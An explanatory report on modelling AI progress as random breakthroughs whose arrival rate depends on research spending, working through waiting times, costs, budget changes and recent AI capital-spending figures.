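# Modelling AI progress as random breakthroughs whose rate depends on research spending

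## What does it mean for a breakthrough to arrive at random, at a rate set by spending?

Random-breakthrough models treat AI progress as a series of separate advances that arrive at unpredictable times. The more a laboratory, or the whole field, spends on research in a given year, the likelier the next advance is to come that year. Economists have modelled inventions this way since around 1980, first to study patent races between firms and then to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, the models can be used to calculate how the likely timing of the next advance would change if research budgets doubled, grew for a decade or collapsed.

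A breakthrough here is an advance that the modeller treats as a single event with a date. Aghion and Howitt (1989), in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction*, had in mind inventions such as the steam engine, the airplane and the computer, though they allowed that an innovation might be just a new generation of goods much like the old ones. There is no official list of breakthroughs, so someone modelling AI could count a new training method, the first system to pass some test, or a much cheaper chip.

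A breakthrough has a size, a date and a cost, which are easy to confuse. In Aghion and Howitt's model, only the date is random, and every innovation cuts production costs by the same fraction. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the size random too, so each new idea multiplies the capability of AI software by a factor that may vary from one idea to the next. In the models that follow, spending affects only the date. A laboratory that doubles its budget can expect the same breakthrough sooner, but has no reason to expect a bigger one. The total cost is yearly spending multiplied by the years of waiting, so even a laboratory with a steady budget cannot know in advance what a breakthrough will cost.

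### From a small daily chance to a waiting time

Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the breakthrough on any given day, whatever happened on the days before. The chance of two days with no breakthrough is 0.999 × 0.999. The chance of a whole year without one is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%, so the laboratory has about a 31% chance of success within its first year.

Nothing important hangs on the day as the unit. Let h stand for the chance per year, here 365 × 0.001 = 0.365, and cut each year into n equal slices with a chance of h/n in each. The chance of no breakthrough in t years is then (1 − h/n)^(nt). As the slices get thinner, this approaches

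P(T > t) = e^(−ht),

where T is the waiting time and e is the constant 2.718. Mathematicians call this the exponential distribution. Statisticians call h the hazard rate or the intensity; for AI, "breakthrough rate" is the plainer name. Its exact meaning is that, over a very short stretch of time, h multiplied by the length of the stretch gives the chance that the breakthrough comes then, provided it has not come already. Because h is a rate and not a probability, it can be larger than 1. A rate of 2 per year does not mean a 200% chance of success within the year. It means a chance of 1 − e^(−2), or 86%.

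Three summary figures follow from the formula:

- The mean wait is 1/h, the area under the curve e^(−ht). For the laboratory above, that is 1,000 days, or 2.74 years.
- The median wait, which half of all waits exceed, is the t that makes e^(−ht) equal one half. It comes to 0.69/h, or about 693 days. The mean is higher because a few very long waits pull it up.
- The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is also 1/h, exactly as large as the mean.

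A quarter of waits end within 288 days, and another quarter last more than 1,386. There is a 10% chance of success in the first 100 days and a 14% chance of still waiting after 2,000. The wait is this uncertain even though everybody in the model knows the odds exactly, so better information about the odds would not reduce the uncertainty.

### Memorylessness, and one wait after another

A person who has rolled a die twenty times without a six is no more likely to get one on the next roll than on the first. Exponential waiting times have the same property, which mathematicians call memorylessness, and the exponential is the only continuous distribution that has it. If s years have passed without success, the chance of waiting at least t more years is e^(−h(s+t)) divided by e^(−hs). The s cancels, leaving e^(−ht), the same chance as at the start. After three years without a breakthrough, the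 laboratory above still has an average of 2.74 years to wait, as it did on its first day.

This is a strong assumption about research, and Aghion and Howitt make it openly. In their model, the arrival rate depends on current research and not on past research, so the dead ends researchers have ruled out, the code they have written and the skills they have learned do not raise their chance of a breakthrough tomorrow.

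How reasonable it is to assume memoryless waits depends partly on what the modeller counts as a breakthrough. Li and colleagues point out that grouping several exponential stages into one "idea" generally gives a waiting time that is no longer exponential. If a breakthrough needs a theoretical insight and then a working prototype, a team that already has the insight is nearer the end than a team that does not, so the remaining wait depends on past progress. Two modellers of the same research therefore cannot both assume memoryless waits if one counts small events and the other counts large ones.

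If a new exponential wait starts each time the last one ends, the breakthroughs form a Poisson process, in which events come one at a time, independently, at a constant average rate h. Over t years the average number of events is ht, and the chance of exactly k events is e^(−ht)·(ht)^k / k!, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. If the laboratory's rate stayed at 0.365 per year for ten years, it would make 3.65 breakthroughs on average and have a 2.6% chance of making none.

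Breakthroughs in such a process come less regularly than most people expect. About 63% of the waits between them are shorter than the mean, which is raised by a minority of long waits, so breakthroughs come in clusters separated by long gaps. Two advances in one year followed by four years with none would need no special explanation.

### Tying the rate to money

So far h has been a given number. The models make it depend on research spending through a power law:

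h = a·I^α.

Here h is the breakthrough rate, in breakthroughs per year, and I is research spending, in dollars per year. Where the data allow, modellers adjust I for changes in the price of researchers and computers, because a budget that doubles only to cover doubled salaries buys no extra research. The spending exponent α has no units and gives the percentage by which h rises when I rises by 1%.

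The remaining symbol, a, is research productivity. It takes in everything about the problem other than the money, and a low value means a hard problem. Its unit is awkward (per year, per dollar-a-year raised to the power α), with the result that a value of a from a model with α = 0.5 cannot be compared with one from a model with α = 1. The way round this is to pick a base level of spending I₀, at which the rate is h₀, and write h = h₀·(I/I₀)^α. The laboratory above could have a base budget of $1 billion a year and a base rate of 0.365. Its rate at other budgets would then be:

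| Spending per year | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| $2 billion | 0.365 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| $4 billion | 0.365 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| $10 billion | 0.365 | 1.15 | 3.65 |

If α = 0, spending has no effect on the rate of breakthroughs. If α = 1, the rate is proportional to spending, so every dollar adds the same amount. If α = 0.5, the laboratory must spend four times as much to double its rate. Spending then has diminishing returns, so each extra dollar in the same year adds less than the one before it. The last dollar adds α times as much to the rate as the average dollar, or half as much when α = 0.5. α can mathematically exceed 1, though most of these models set it below 1.

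The rate depends only on current spending, so the model is also memoryless about past spending. If α is above 0 and a funder cuts the budget to zero, the rate immediately falls to zero. If the funder then restores the budget, the rate returns to its previous level, and the earlier research does not raise it any further.

### Where the parts come from

The exponential waiting time came into this line of economics through models of patent races, in which firms spend money to improve their chances of inventing something first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, list Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) among the early models. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes the common set-up, in which a firm's time to success is exponentially distributed and is shorter on average when the firm invests more.

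Aghion and Howitt extended random arrival from a single invention to the whole economy. In their model, innovations arrive as a Poisson process at the rate λn, where n is the amount of labour in research and λ is a constant. A firm with z researchers innovates at the rate λz, independently of its rivals, and the firms' rates add up. This is the α = 1 case, with workers in place of dollars. They wanted growth to be discontinuous because they shared the view of many economic historians that single breakthroughs affect the whole economy and do not average out across industries. They also wanted the randomness to have an economic cause. Firms do research to earn the monopoly profits that a patent brings, so the profits on offer determine how much research they do and therefore how often innovations arrive. Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel memorial prize in economics for this theory.

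The exponent α comes from a different source. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) objected that many growth models of the time predicted faster growth from a larger research effort, which had not happened in the industrialised economies. In his alternative, ideas arrive smoothly rather than at random. The number found each year depends on the number of researchers raised to a power, usually below 1, so each extra researcher adds fewer ideas than the last. It also depends on the stock of ideas already found, raised to a separate power that determines whether ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Only the power on research effort corresponds to α.

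Aghion and Howitt use λ for the productivity constant (a in this report), while writers following Jones use it for the exponent (α in this report).

Later economists have combined randomness with diminishing returns. *Basically Trapped* (2025) models how firms divide their efforts between basic and applied research. In it, a firm's innovation rate rises by γ% when its research spending rises by 1%, with γ between 0 and 1, so γ is α for a single firm. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), discoveries arrive as a Poisson process, and the diminishing returns come from crowding, as each firm's rate falls when the number of active firms, N, rises. If a 1% rise in N always lowers each firm's rate by e%, with e between 0 and 1, the rate for all firms together is proportional to N^(1−e). This has the form a·I^α, with the number of firms in place of spending and α = 1 − e.

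No canonical paper or post seems to state h = a·I^α as a model of the next AI breakthrough. The model combines the parts above, some of which also appear in related AI models. Some of those models include random arrival but not the effect of spending on its rate. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains a forecasting method by Tom Davidson that, in its simplest form, treats each year of research as a trial with some unknown probability of producing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. In *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, Gries and Naudé (2022) model a firm whose prospective profit from AGI jumps at random moments, up with breakthroughs and down with backlashes such as the funding collapses of past "AI winters". The jumps have a constant frequency, so the firm can decide how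 long to keep paying for research but cannot make breakthroughs more frequent by spending more.

Some other papers apply the hazard rate to a danger rather than a breakthrough. The "hazard" in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) is a risk that depends on how capable AI has become and that safety research can reduce. Fudenberg and Koh use the word in a similar way. In their model, technology advances at a steady speed, and a catastrophe that ends every firm's profits strikes at random. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), the arrival of AGI depends on both resources and chance. A firm that puts more of its resources into speed has a better chance of reaching AGI first but has less left over for safety, and more resources per firm always bring the expected arrival forward.

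Li and colleagues work out the random timing in the most detail. They start from a smooth growth equation of Jones's type, in which AI systems themselves do the research, and replace continuous progress with separate ideas that arrive after exponentially distributed waits. The arrival rate is a power of current capability and has no spending term. They call this one workable random version of the smooth equation, because the average pace of progress does not determine how the jumps occur. The same caution applies to h = a·I^α, since someone could accept that research effort has diminishing returns, and even agree on the exponent, but still reject the memoryless wait.

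## How much sooner does a breakthrough come if spending rises once and stays there?

The simplest change to a research budget is a permanent one, where a funder raises yearly spending to a new level and holds it there until the breakthrough comes. The early patent-race models covered only this case. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on AI races, points out that they tied the speed of research to a single investment choice, and that spending plans that vary over time came later.

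Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year and has a breakthrough rate of 10% a year, with a spending exponent α of 0.5. This exponent keeps the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate.

### The expected wait

Putting h = a·I^α into the mean wait, 1/h, gives

E[T] = 1/(a·I^α),

where E[T] is the expected, or mean, waiting time. If the funder multiplies spending by m, the new mean wait is 1/(a·(mI)^α), which is m^(−α) times the old one. The laboratory's mean wait is 10 years. Doubling its budget multiplies that by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, so the mean wait becomes 7.1 years.

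Research productivity, a, cancels out of the ratio between the mean waits before and after a budget rise. We can therefore calculate what fraction of the wait would remain from α and the size of the rise, even if we don't know how hard the problem is. To convert that fraction into years, we also need a value for a.

| Spending exponent α | Mean wait after doubling spending (old wait = 1) | Mean wait after a tenfold rise (old wait = 1) | Spending multiple that halves the mean wait |
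|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2 |

The last column gives the spending multiple m that halves the mean wait. It is 2^(1/α), the solution of m^(−α) = ½, and it rises steeply as α falls. Each further halving multiplies spending by the same factor again, so to cut the mean wait from 10 years to 2.5, the laboratory would have to spend 16 times as much if α is 0.5, and about 100 times as much if α is 0.3. *Basically Trapped* also works back from the result, expressing a firm's research costs in terms of the skilled labour it must hire to reach the innovation rate it wants.

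Because the model is memoryless, a budget rise shortens the mean remaining wait by the same amount whenever it happens. If the laboratory has already worked for six years without success and then doubles its budget, the mean remaining wait drops from 10 years to 7.1. Delaying the rise reduces the expected saving, though, because the breakthrough may come first. If the funder plans today to double the budget in five years, there is a 39% chance that the breakthrough comes before the rise, so the expected saving is 1.8 years instead of 2.9.

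All of this assumes that higher spending shortens every part of the wait. If spending cannot shorten some part, such as a fixed period of testing, the factor m^(−α) applies only to the rest.

### The time saved by each extra dollar

For a small increase in the budget, calculus gives the saving directly. Each extra dollar of yearly spending shortens the mean wait by

α/(a·I^(1+α)),

which is the same as α times the current mean wait, divided by current yearly spending. Here a dollar means a dollar a year, paid every year until the breakthrough.

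At a budget of $1 billion, an extra $100 million a year brings the laboratory's breakthrough forward by a little under six months on average. The same increase saves about two months at a budget of $2 billion and about six days at $10 billion.

Diminishing returns account for part of this fall. But the saving would shrink even if α were 1 and every dollar added the same amount to the rate, because each increase leaves less waiting time to save. The laboratory's mean wait would then be 10 years at $1 billion, 5 at $2 billion, 3.3 at $3 billion and 2.5 at $4 billion. The fourth billion would raise the rate by as much as the second, but would save 10 months instead of 5 years.

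### The expected bill

A laboratory with a bigger budget pays more each year but expects to pay for fewer years. Its expected total bill is yearly spending multiplied by the mean wait:

I × 1/(a·I^α) = I^(1−α)/a.

Multiplying yearly spending by m therefore multiplies the expected total cost by m^(1−α). At α = 0.5, doubling yearly spending raises the expected cost by 41%, in this case from $10 billion over a mean of 10 years to $14.1 billion over a mean of 7.1 years. The increase would be 62% at α = 0.3 and 23% at α = 0.7. At α = 1 the expected cost would not change, because the laboratory would spend twice as much per year for half as long on average.

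The formula holds only if the laboratory can stop paying on the day it succeeds. In the patent race in Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, firms instead commit their whole investment at the start, so doubling the investment doubles the cost, however soon the firm succeeds. In Lee and Wilde (1980), *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, each firm pays a fixed sum at the start and then a running cost until one of them succeeds. With no rivals, no fixed sum and no discounting, the expected cost in their model is I/h, the same as the bill above.

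Discounting means counting a payment as worth less the later it falls due. If r is the yearly discount rate, the expected discounted bill is I/(h + r). At a rate of 5%, doubling the laboratory's budget raises this bill by 57%, from $6.7 billion to $10.4 billion. The increase is larger than the 41% without discounting because the bigger budget makes the payments fall earlier, so they are discounted less. For the same reason, doubling the budget at α = 1 would add 20% to the discounted bill, although it would add nothing to the undiscounted one.

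If we again ignore discounting, the laboratory's expected bill at α = 0.5, in billions of dollars, is 100 divided by its mean wait in years. Cutting the mean wait from 10 years to 9 adds $1.1 billion to the bill. Cutting it from 5 to 4 adds $5 billion, and from 2 to 1 adds $50 billion.

Economists who studied weapons development in the 1960s drew the same kind of curve. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, derived it without assuming that extra money makes researchers less productive. He imagined a team with many possible approaches to a problem, each of which costs the same, takes one full period to try and has the same small chance of working. With ten approaches and a 20% chance for each, the team has an 89% chance of success whether it tries them together or in sequence. If it tries all ten at once, it finishes in one period and pays for ten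 trials. If it tries them one at a time and stops at the first success, it takes about 4.5 periods on average but pays for only one trial in each.

In Scherer's model, going faster costs more because a hurried team starts trials before earlier ones finish, and so pays for some that an earlier success would have made unnecessary. The random-breakthrough formula has no such waste at α = 1, because spending stops as soon as the breakthrough occurs. Real experiments and training runs take time to finish, so they are closer to Scherer's trials in this respect.

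In an example with 60 approaches spread over six periods, Scherer also compared steady effort with the cheapest schedule. The cheapest schedule started with few trials and added more later, but it cost only 3.3% less than running an equal number in each period. This gives some support for assuming a constant budget, at least when the total number of trials is fixed.

A faster research plan can cost less than one slower plan but more than another. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, returns to an example by the economist Richard Nelson about designing a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that it reveals a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design needs another $100 million and 50 months. On average, the whole project costs $90 million and takes 58 months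 if one prototype is built. Building two at once lowers these averages to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the Air Force is less likely to be left with only an expensive design. Scherer answered that Nelson had left out a slower plan, which is to build up to three prototypes one after another and stop at the first good one. That plan would cost $80.4 million and take 65.7 months on average, so it is cheaper than building two at once but slower.

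Overheads can also make the faster plan cheaper. Scherer recalls General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisting that the quickest approach was also the least expensive. If a project has to pay for buildings, managers and support staff until it ends, finishing sooner reduces their total cost.

The formula for the expected bill, I^(1−α)/a, leaves out overheads, so it gives the absurd result that whenever α is below 1, the cheapest plan is to spend almost nothing and wait almost forever. On $10 million a year, the laboratory would have a mean wait of 100 years and an expected bill of $1 billion, a tenth of the original. With overheads of f dollars a year, the expected bill becomes (I + f)/(a·I^α), which is lowest when I = f·α/(1−α). At α = 0.5, this research budget equals the overheads. A laboratory spending less than that can get its breakthrough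 both sooner and more cheaply by spending more, as Schriever claimed, while a laboratory already spending more can only get it sooner by raising its expected bill. Loury's model also has a most cost-effective research budget if returns increase at first and diminish only after some level of investment.

Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) tried to measure this trade-off in real companies. They presented time-cost curves for 29 product innovations and examined what determines the elasticity of cost with respect to time, which is the percentage change in cost when the time allowed changes by 1%. In the random-breakthrough model without overheads, a 1% cut in the mean wait raises the expected total cost by about (1−α)/α per cent. That is 1% at α = 0.5, 2.3% at α = 0.3 and nothing at α = 1. Such measurements are only loosely comparable with α, because a company developing a product can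 usually plan a completion date, but a laboratory hoping for a breakthrough cannot.

### Why a shorter expected wait is not a date

A funder may care less about the mean wait than about the chance of success by some deadline. *Tournaments with a Standard* covers patent races of this kind, in which an innovation that arrives after the deadline earns nothing. For the laboratory with α = 0.5, the chance of a breakthrough within t years, 1 − e^(−ht), comes to:

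| Spending per year | Mean wait | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 years | 9.5% | 39.3% | 63.2% |
| $2 billion | 7.1 years | 13.2% | 50.7% | 75.7% |
| $10 billion | 3.2 years | 27.1% | 79.4% | 95.8% |

Doubling the budget adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of success within a year and about 12 to the chance within ten. The gain is largest, at less than 13 points, for a deadline a little over eight years away. It is smaller for much nearer deadlines because success is unlikely on either budget, and for much later ones because success is likely on both.

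Even at α = 1, doubling the budget would less than double these chances. The ten-year chance, for example, would rise from 63% to 86%, since it cannot exceed 100%. *Market Structure and Schumpeterian Growth* makes the general point for a growth model with discrete time periods. Even if the underlying rate rises in proportion to research effort, each extra unit of effort must add less than the last to the chance of success within a period.

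The wait also varies very widely around its mean. The chance of still waiting after time t is e^(−ht), which falls to 0.9 at 0.105 times the mean and to 0.1 at 2.3 times the mean. On $1 billion a year, the laboratory therefore has a 10% chance of succeeding within about 13 months and a 10% chance of waiting more than 23 years. On $2 billion, those times are about 9 months and 16.3 years.

Extra spending shortens all these waits by the same proportion. The gap between the short and long limits shrinks in years, but the long limit is still 22 times the short one, so more spending doesn't make the timing more predictable relative to the length of the wait. Li and colleagues find something similar in their model of AI systems that speed up their own improvement. Even when the model's parameters are known, uncertainty about the time remaining shrinks only in proportion to that time.

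Breakthrough times vary so much that the outcomes on different budgets overlap heavily. Suppose two laboratories work on separate, equally hard problems, one with $1 billion a year and the other with $2 billion. The chance that a given laboratory finishes first is its own rate divided by the sum of the two rates, so the laboratory with $1 billion finishes first 41% of the time. Against a laboratory with ten times its budget, it would still finish first 24% of the time. Which laboratory finished first is therefore only weak evidence of which had the larger budget.

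If the laboratory doubles its budget in January 2027 and keeps it there, the mean wait is 7.1 years, which puts the mean arrival date in early 2034. The breakthrough has a 63% chance of arriving before then and a 50% chance of arriving before the end of 2031. The chance that it arrives during 2034 is only about 5%. The most likely single year is 2027, at 13%, because the breakthrough can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't already arrived.

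## What happens when spending grows every year, surges or collapses?

AI spending has recently grown year after year instead of rising once and staying level, and it could also crash. The breakthrough rate changes with spending, so the formula e^(−ht), which requires a constant rate h, no longer applies.

To handle a changing rate, use the same thin slices of time as for a constant rate, but give each slice its own rate. The chance of no breakthrough then becomes

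P(T > t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds = ∫₀ᵗ a·I(s)^α ds.

The symbol ∫ means adding up over time. H(t), the cumulative hazard, is the breakthrough rate added up from the start to time t.

If the laboratory with a rate of 10% a year at $1 billion and an α of 0.5 spends $1 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion in three successive years, its rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The cumulative hazard is 0.4, so the chance of no breakthrough in those three years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Spending the $4 billion first would not change that, but it would raise the chance of a breakthrough in the first year from 9.5% to 18%.

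Equivalently, each breakthrough has a random target, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and arrives when the cumulative hazard, H(t), reaches that target. Spending determines how fast H(t) rises. Half of all targets lie below 0.693, so the median wait is the time H(t) takes to reach 0.693. With constant spending of $1 billion a year, H(t) rises by 0.1 each year and the median wait is 6.9 years.

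### Steady growth

Suppose spending grows continuously at the rate g, so that I(t) = I₀·e^(gt). The breakthrough rate then grows more slowly, at αg, from its starting value h₀. Adding it up gives

P(T > t) = exp(−h₀(e^(αgt) − 1)/(αg)),

where exp(x) is another way to write e^x. Setting the cumulative hazard equal to 0.693 and solving for t gives

median wait = ln(1 + αg·0.693/h₀)/(αg),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the laboratory's spending doubles every year, g is 0.693 and αg is 0.347. The bracket comes to 3.40, its logarithm is 1.22, and dividing by 0.347 gives a median of 3.5 years, about half the 6.9 years at constant spending.

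Annual growth in spending mainly shortens the longest waits. The shortest tenth of the laboratory's waits end within 11 months, compared with 13 months on a constant budget, but the longest tenth last more than 6.3 years instead of more than 23. The mean wait falls from 10 years to 3.6. Growth therefore makes the timing more predictable, whereas a one-off rise shortens every wait by the same proportion. By the median date, the growing laboratory is spending $11.6 billion a year and has spent $15 billion in total, compared with a total of $6.9 billion by the median date on the constant budget.

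Suppose the funder doubles the budget today, on top of any growth already planned. The table gives the median wait in years for a starting rate of 10%.

| α | Constant spending | Constant, after one doubling | Doubling yearly | Doubling yearly, after one extra doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

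At α = 0.5, the extra doubling cuts the median wait by 29% (two years) if spending is otherwise constant, but by only 19% (eight months) if spending is already doubling every year.

If a laboratory's budget already doubles every year, doubling it today brings the breakthrough forward by at most a year, because the laboratory would have had the extra money in a year anyway. The actual gain is a little less than a year, because by moving a year ahead on its spending schedule, the laboratory skips the research it would have done in that year.

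This limit applies at any α and matters most for hard problems. With a starting rate of 1% a year instead of 10%, doubling a constant budget cuts the median wait from 69 years to 49. If spending already doubles every year, an extra doubling cuts the median wait from 9.3 years to 8.3.

### Surges, cuts and pauses

During a one-year surge to $2 billion, the laboratory builds up as much cumulative hazard as it would in 1.41 ordinary years. If the breakthrough doesn't come during the surge, the rate returns to 10% and the mean remaining wait is again 10 years. Any wait that outlasts the surge therefore ends about five months sooner than it would have without it. The surge lowers the overall mean wait from 10 years to 9.6, whereas a permanent doubling of spending would lower it to 7.1.

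With diminishing returns, a short surge is also an inefficient way to spend a fixed sum. Suppose a donor gives the laboratory an extra $9 billion. If the laboratory spends it all in the first year, its chance of success that year rises from 9.5% to 27%, and its chance within ten years rises from 63% to 70%. If it spreads the money evenly over ten years, the first-year chance rises only to 13%, but the ten-year chance rises to 75%. The surge is still better for a funder who needs the breakthrough almost immediately.

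Permanently halving the budget multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, which raises the expected wait by 41%, from 10 years to 14.1. The wait would rise by 23% at α = 0.3 and by 62% at α = 0.7.

A temporary slump does less harm. Historians usually date the two AI winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, or about six years each. If the laboratory's budget halved for six years and then recovered, the laboratory would do as much research during the slump as it normally does in 4.2 years. A breakthrough that came after the slump would therefore arrive 1.8 years later than it would have without the slump.

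For a laboratory whose spending doubles every year, losing the growth can be worse than losing half the budget. If a crash halves its budget today but growth resumes at once, the median wait rises from 3.5 years to 4.3. If the budget instead stays at today's level permanently, the median wait rises to 6.9 years. If a crash halves the budget and ends the growth, it rises to 9.8 years.

If spending keeps shrinking, the breakthrough may never come, because the cumulative hazard approaches a ceiling and can't reach any target above it. If the laboratory's budget fell by 10% every year, there would be a 15% chance that the breakthrough never came. If the budget halved every year, the chance would be 75%.

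If spending stops, the breakthrough rate falls to zero until spending resumes. If the laboratory on a constant budget stops today for one year and then returns to $1 billion, every possible arrival date becomes a year later. The laboratory could recover part of the delay by saving the unspent $1 billion and adding it to the next year's budget. If the breakthrough still hadn't arrived by the end of that second year, it would then come seven months late instead of twelve.

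With a growing budget, the delay from a one-year stop depends on whether the budget keeps growing during the stop. If growth also stops, the laboratory restarts at the spending level it left, and the whole schedule slips by a year. If the budget instead rejoins its old path after the stop, the median slips by only four months, because the laboratory has missed the year in which it would have spent least. Both cases assume that research restarts immediately at full speed. A laboratory that had dismissed its staff would take longer to reach full speed, while one that had kept them might have made some theoretical progress during the stop.

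### What the recent spending boom would imply

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most AI infrastructure. Capital spending is money for long-lived assets such as buildings and computer chips. The paper uses these figures to infer how large a jump in productivity the firms must expect, but they also give a rough idea of how much the boom could have raised the breakthrough rate. The last three columns below give the rate as a multiple of its 2022 level, assuming that research productivity has not changed and research spending has grown in proportion to capital spending.

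| Year | Capital spending | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | $150 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Forecast spending for 2026 is almost five times the 2022 figure, but the implied rate of breakthroughs is only 1.6 to 3 times as high. All of the growth in spending came after 2023, with increases of 51% in 2024, 69% in 2025 and a forecast 98% in 2026. Yearly doubling therefore describes the latest year fairly well, but average growth over the whole period was about 49% a year.

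The firms have since raised their plans. At the end of October 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the year's total for the four firms other than Oracle at $720–740 billion, compared with $690 billion in Wachter and Wachter's forecast. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in its fiscal year to May 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). Adding Oracle's spending brings the total to $776–796 billion. This barely changes the rate, as the multiples only move to 1.6, about 2.25 and 3.1.

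Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the largest data-centre operators. Oracle, however, expects its capital spending to peak in this fiscal year and the next, then decline in fiscal 2029, according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*.

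Capital spending is a poor stand-in for research spending, though. Wachter and Wachter point out that the totals include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, which probably made up a much larger share before the boom. If the five firms had spent $100 billion a year on these throughout, their AI spending would have risen twelvefold, from $55 billion to $655 billion. The implied breakthrough rate at α = 0.5 would then have risen by a factor of 3.5 instead of 2.2. The totals also leave out researchers' salaries and the spending of smaller data-centre owners, which came to about $38 billion in 2025.

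Much of the AI hardware serves customers, and the share used for research can change quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $2.4 billion on computing power for paying customers in the first half of 2026. It spent at least an estimated $5.9 billion on computing power for training, research and its own use of Claude, up from at least $1.2 billion a year earlier. Its research computing bill therefore appears to have risen about fivefold in one year, while the five firms' capital spending took four years to rise that much. At α = 0.5, a fivefold rise would multiply the breakthrough rate by 2.2.

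The multiple also depends on how long capital spending takes to become working computers. Anthropic attributes part of its recent growth to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If the delay is a year, research in 2026 depends on spending in 2025, and the multiple at α = 0.5 is 1.6 instead of 2.2.

The equipment also lasts for years. Fitzgerald notes that Alphabet told investors its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. If the five firms bought nothing for a year, they would still have most of their computers and could continue their research. A crash in capital spending would first slow the growth of computing power and reduce the total only later, as old machines wore out. To model such a crash, it would be better for the variable I to represent the computing power in use for research than that year's spending on new machines.

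### The same question without luck

Some models of AI progress also connect its speed to computing power (compute) but leave out randomness. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ask what would happen if compute grew more slowly. They measure progress by the "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a human and still be completed by an AI system with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

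In their model, the time horizon depends on the compute used to train a system, multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. The pace of improvement follows Jones's growth equation, with experimental compute as the research effort. If compute grows steadily, the algorithms eventually improve at a steady rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. Since the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates over the period, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

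They tested one part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The line flattened slightly for the largest models, and they do not treat the test as decisive because it covers only two families.

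The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues after that. AI systems that succeed at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that succeed 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. More difficult milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves on a certain date, a milestone that had been due two years after that date arrives two years late, and one that had been due five years after it arrives five years late.

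The random-breakthrough model gives a similar pattern, except that slower spending growth adds most to the wait when luck is bad, rather than when the problem is difficult. Suppose the laboratory's spending doubles every year for two years, then slows to doubling every two years. The median wait rises by only about two months, from 3.5 years to 3.7, but the wait that only a tenth of cases exceed rises by a year and a half, from 6.3 years to 7.8.

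If spending and research productivity stay constant, breakthroughs in the random model arrive at the same average rate forever. In the compute-slowdown model, progress on a constant supply of compute keeps slowing, because improvements to algorithms get harder to find. If they do get harder to find, the random model overestimates progress under constant spending over a long series of breakthroughs.

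The projected delays depend heavily on three assumptions:

- Compute, not researchers' labour, limits progress on algorithms. If human labour matters too and keeps growing, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.
- AI systems cannot speed up their own improvement without more compute. If they could, a compute slowdown might cause little delay.
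- The benefit of extra training compute doesn't diminish. When they let it diminish in line with the slight flattening in their data, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

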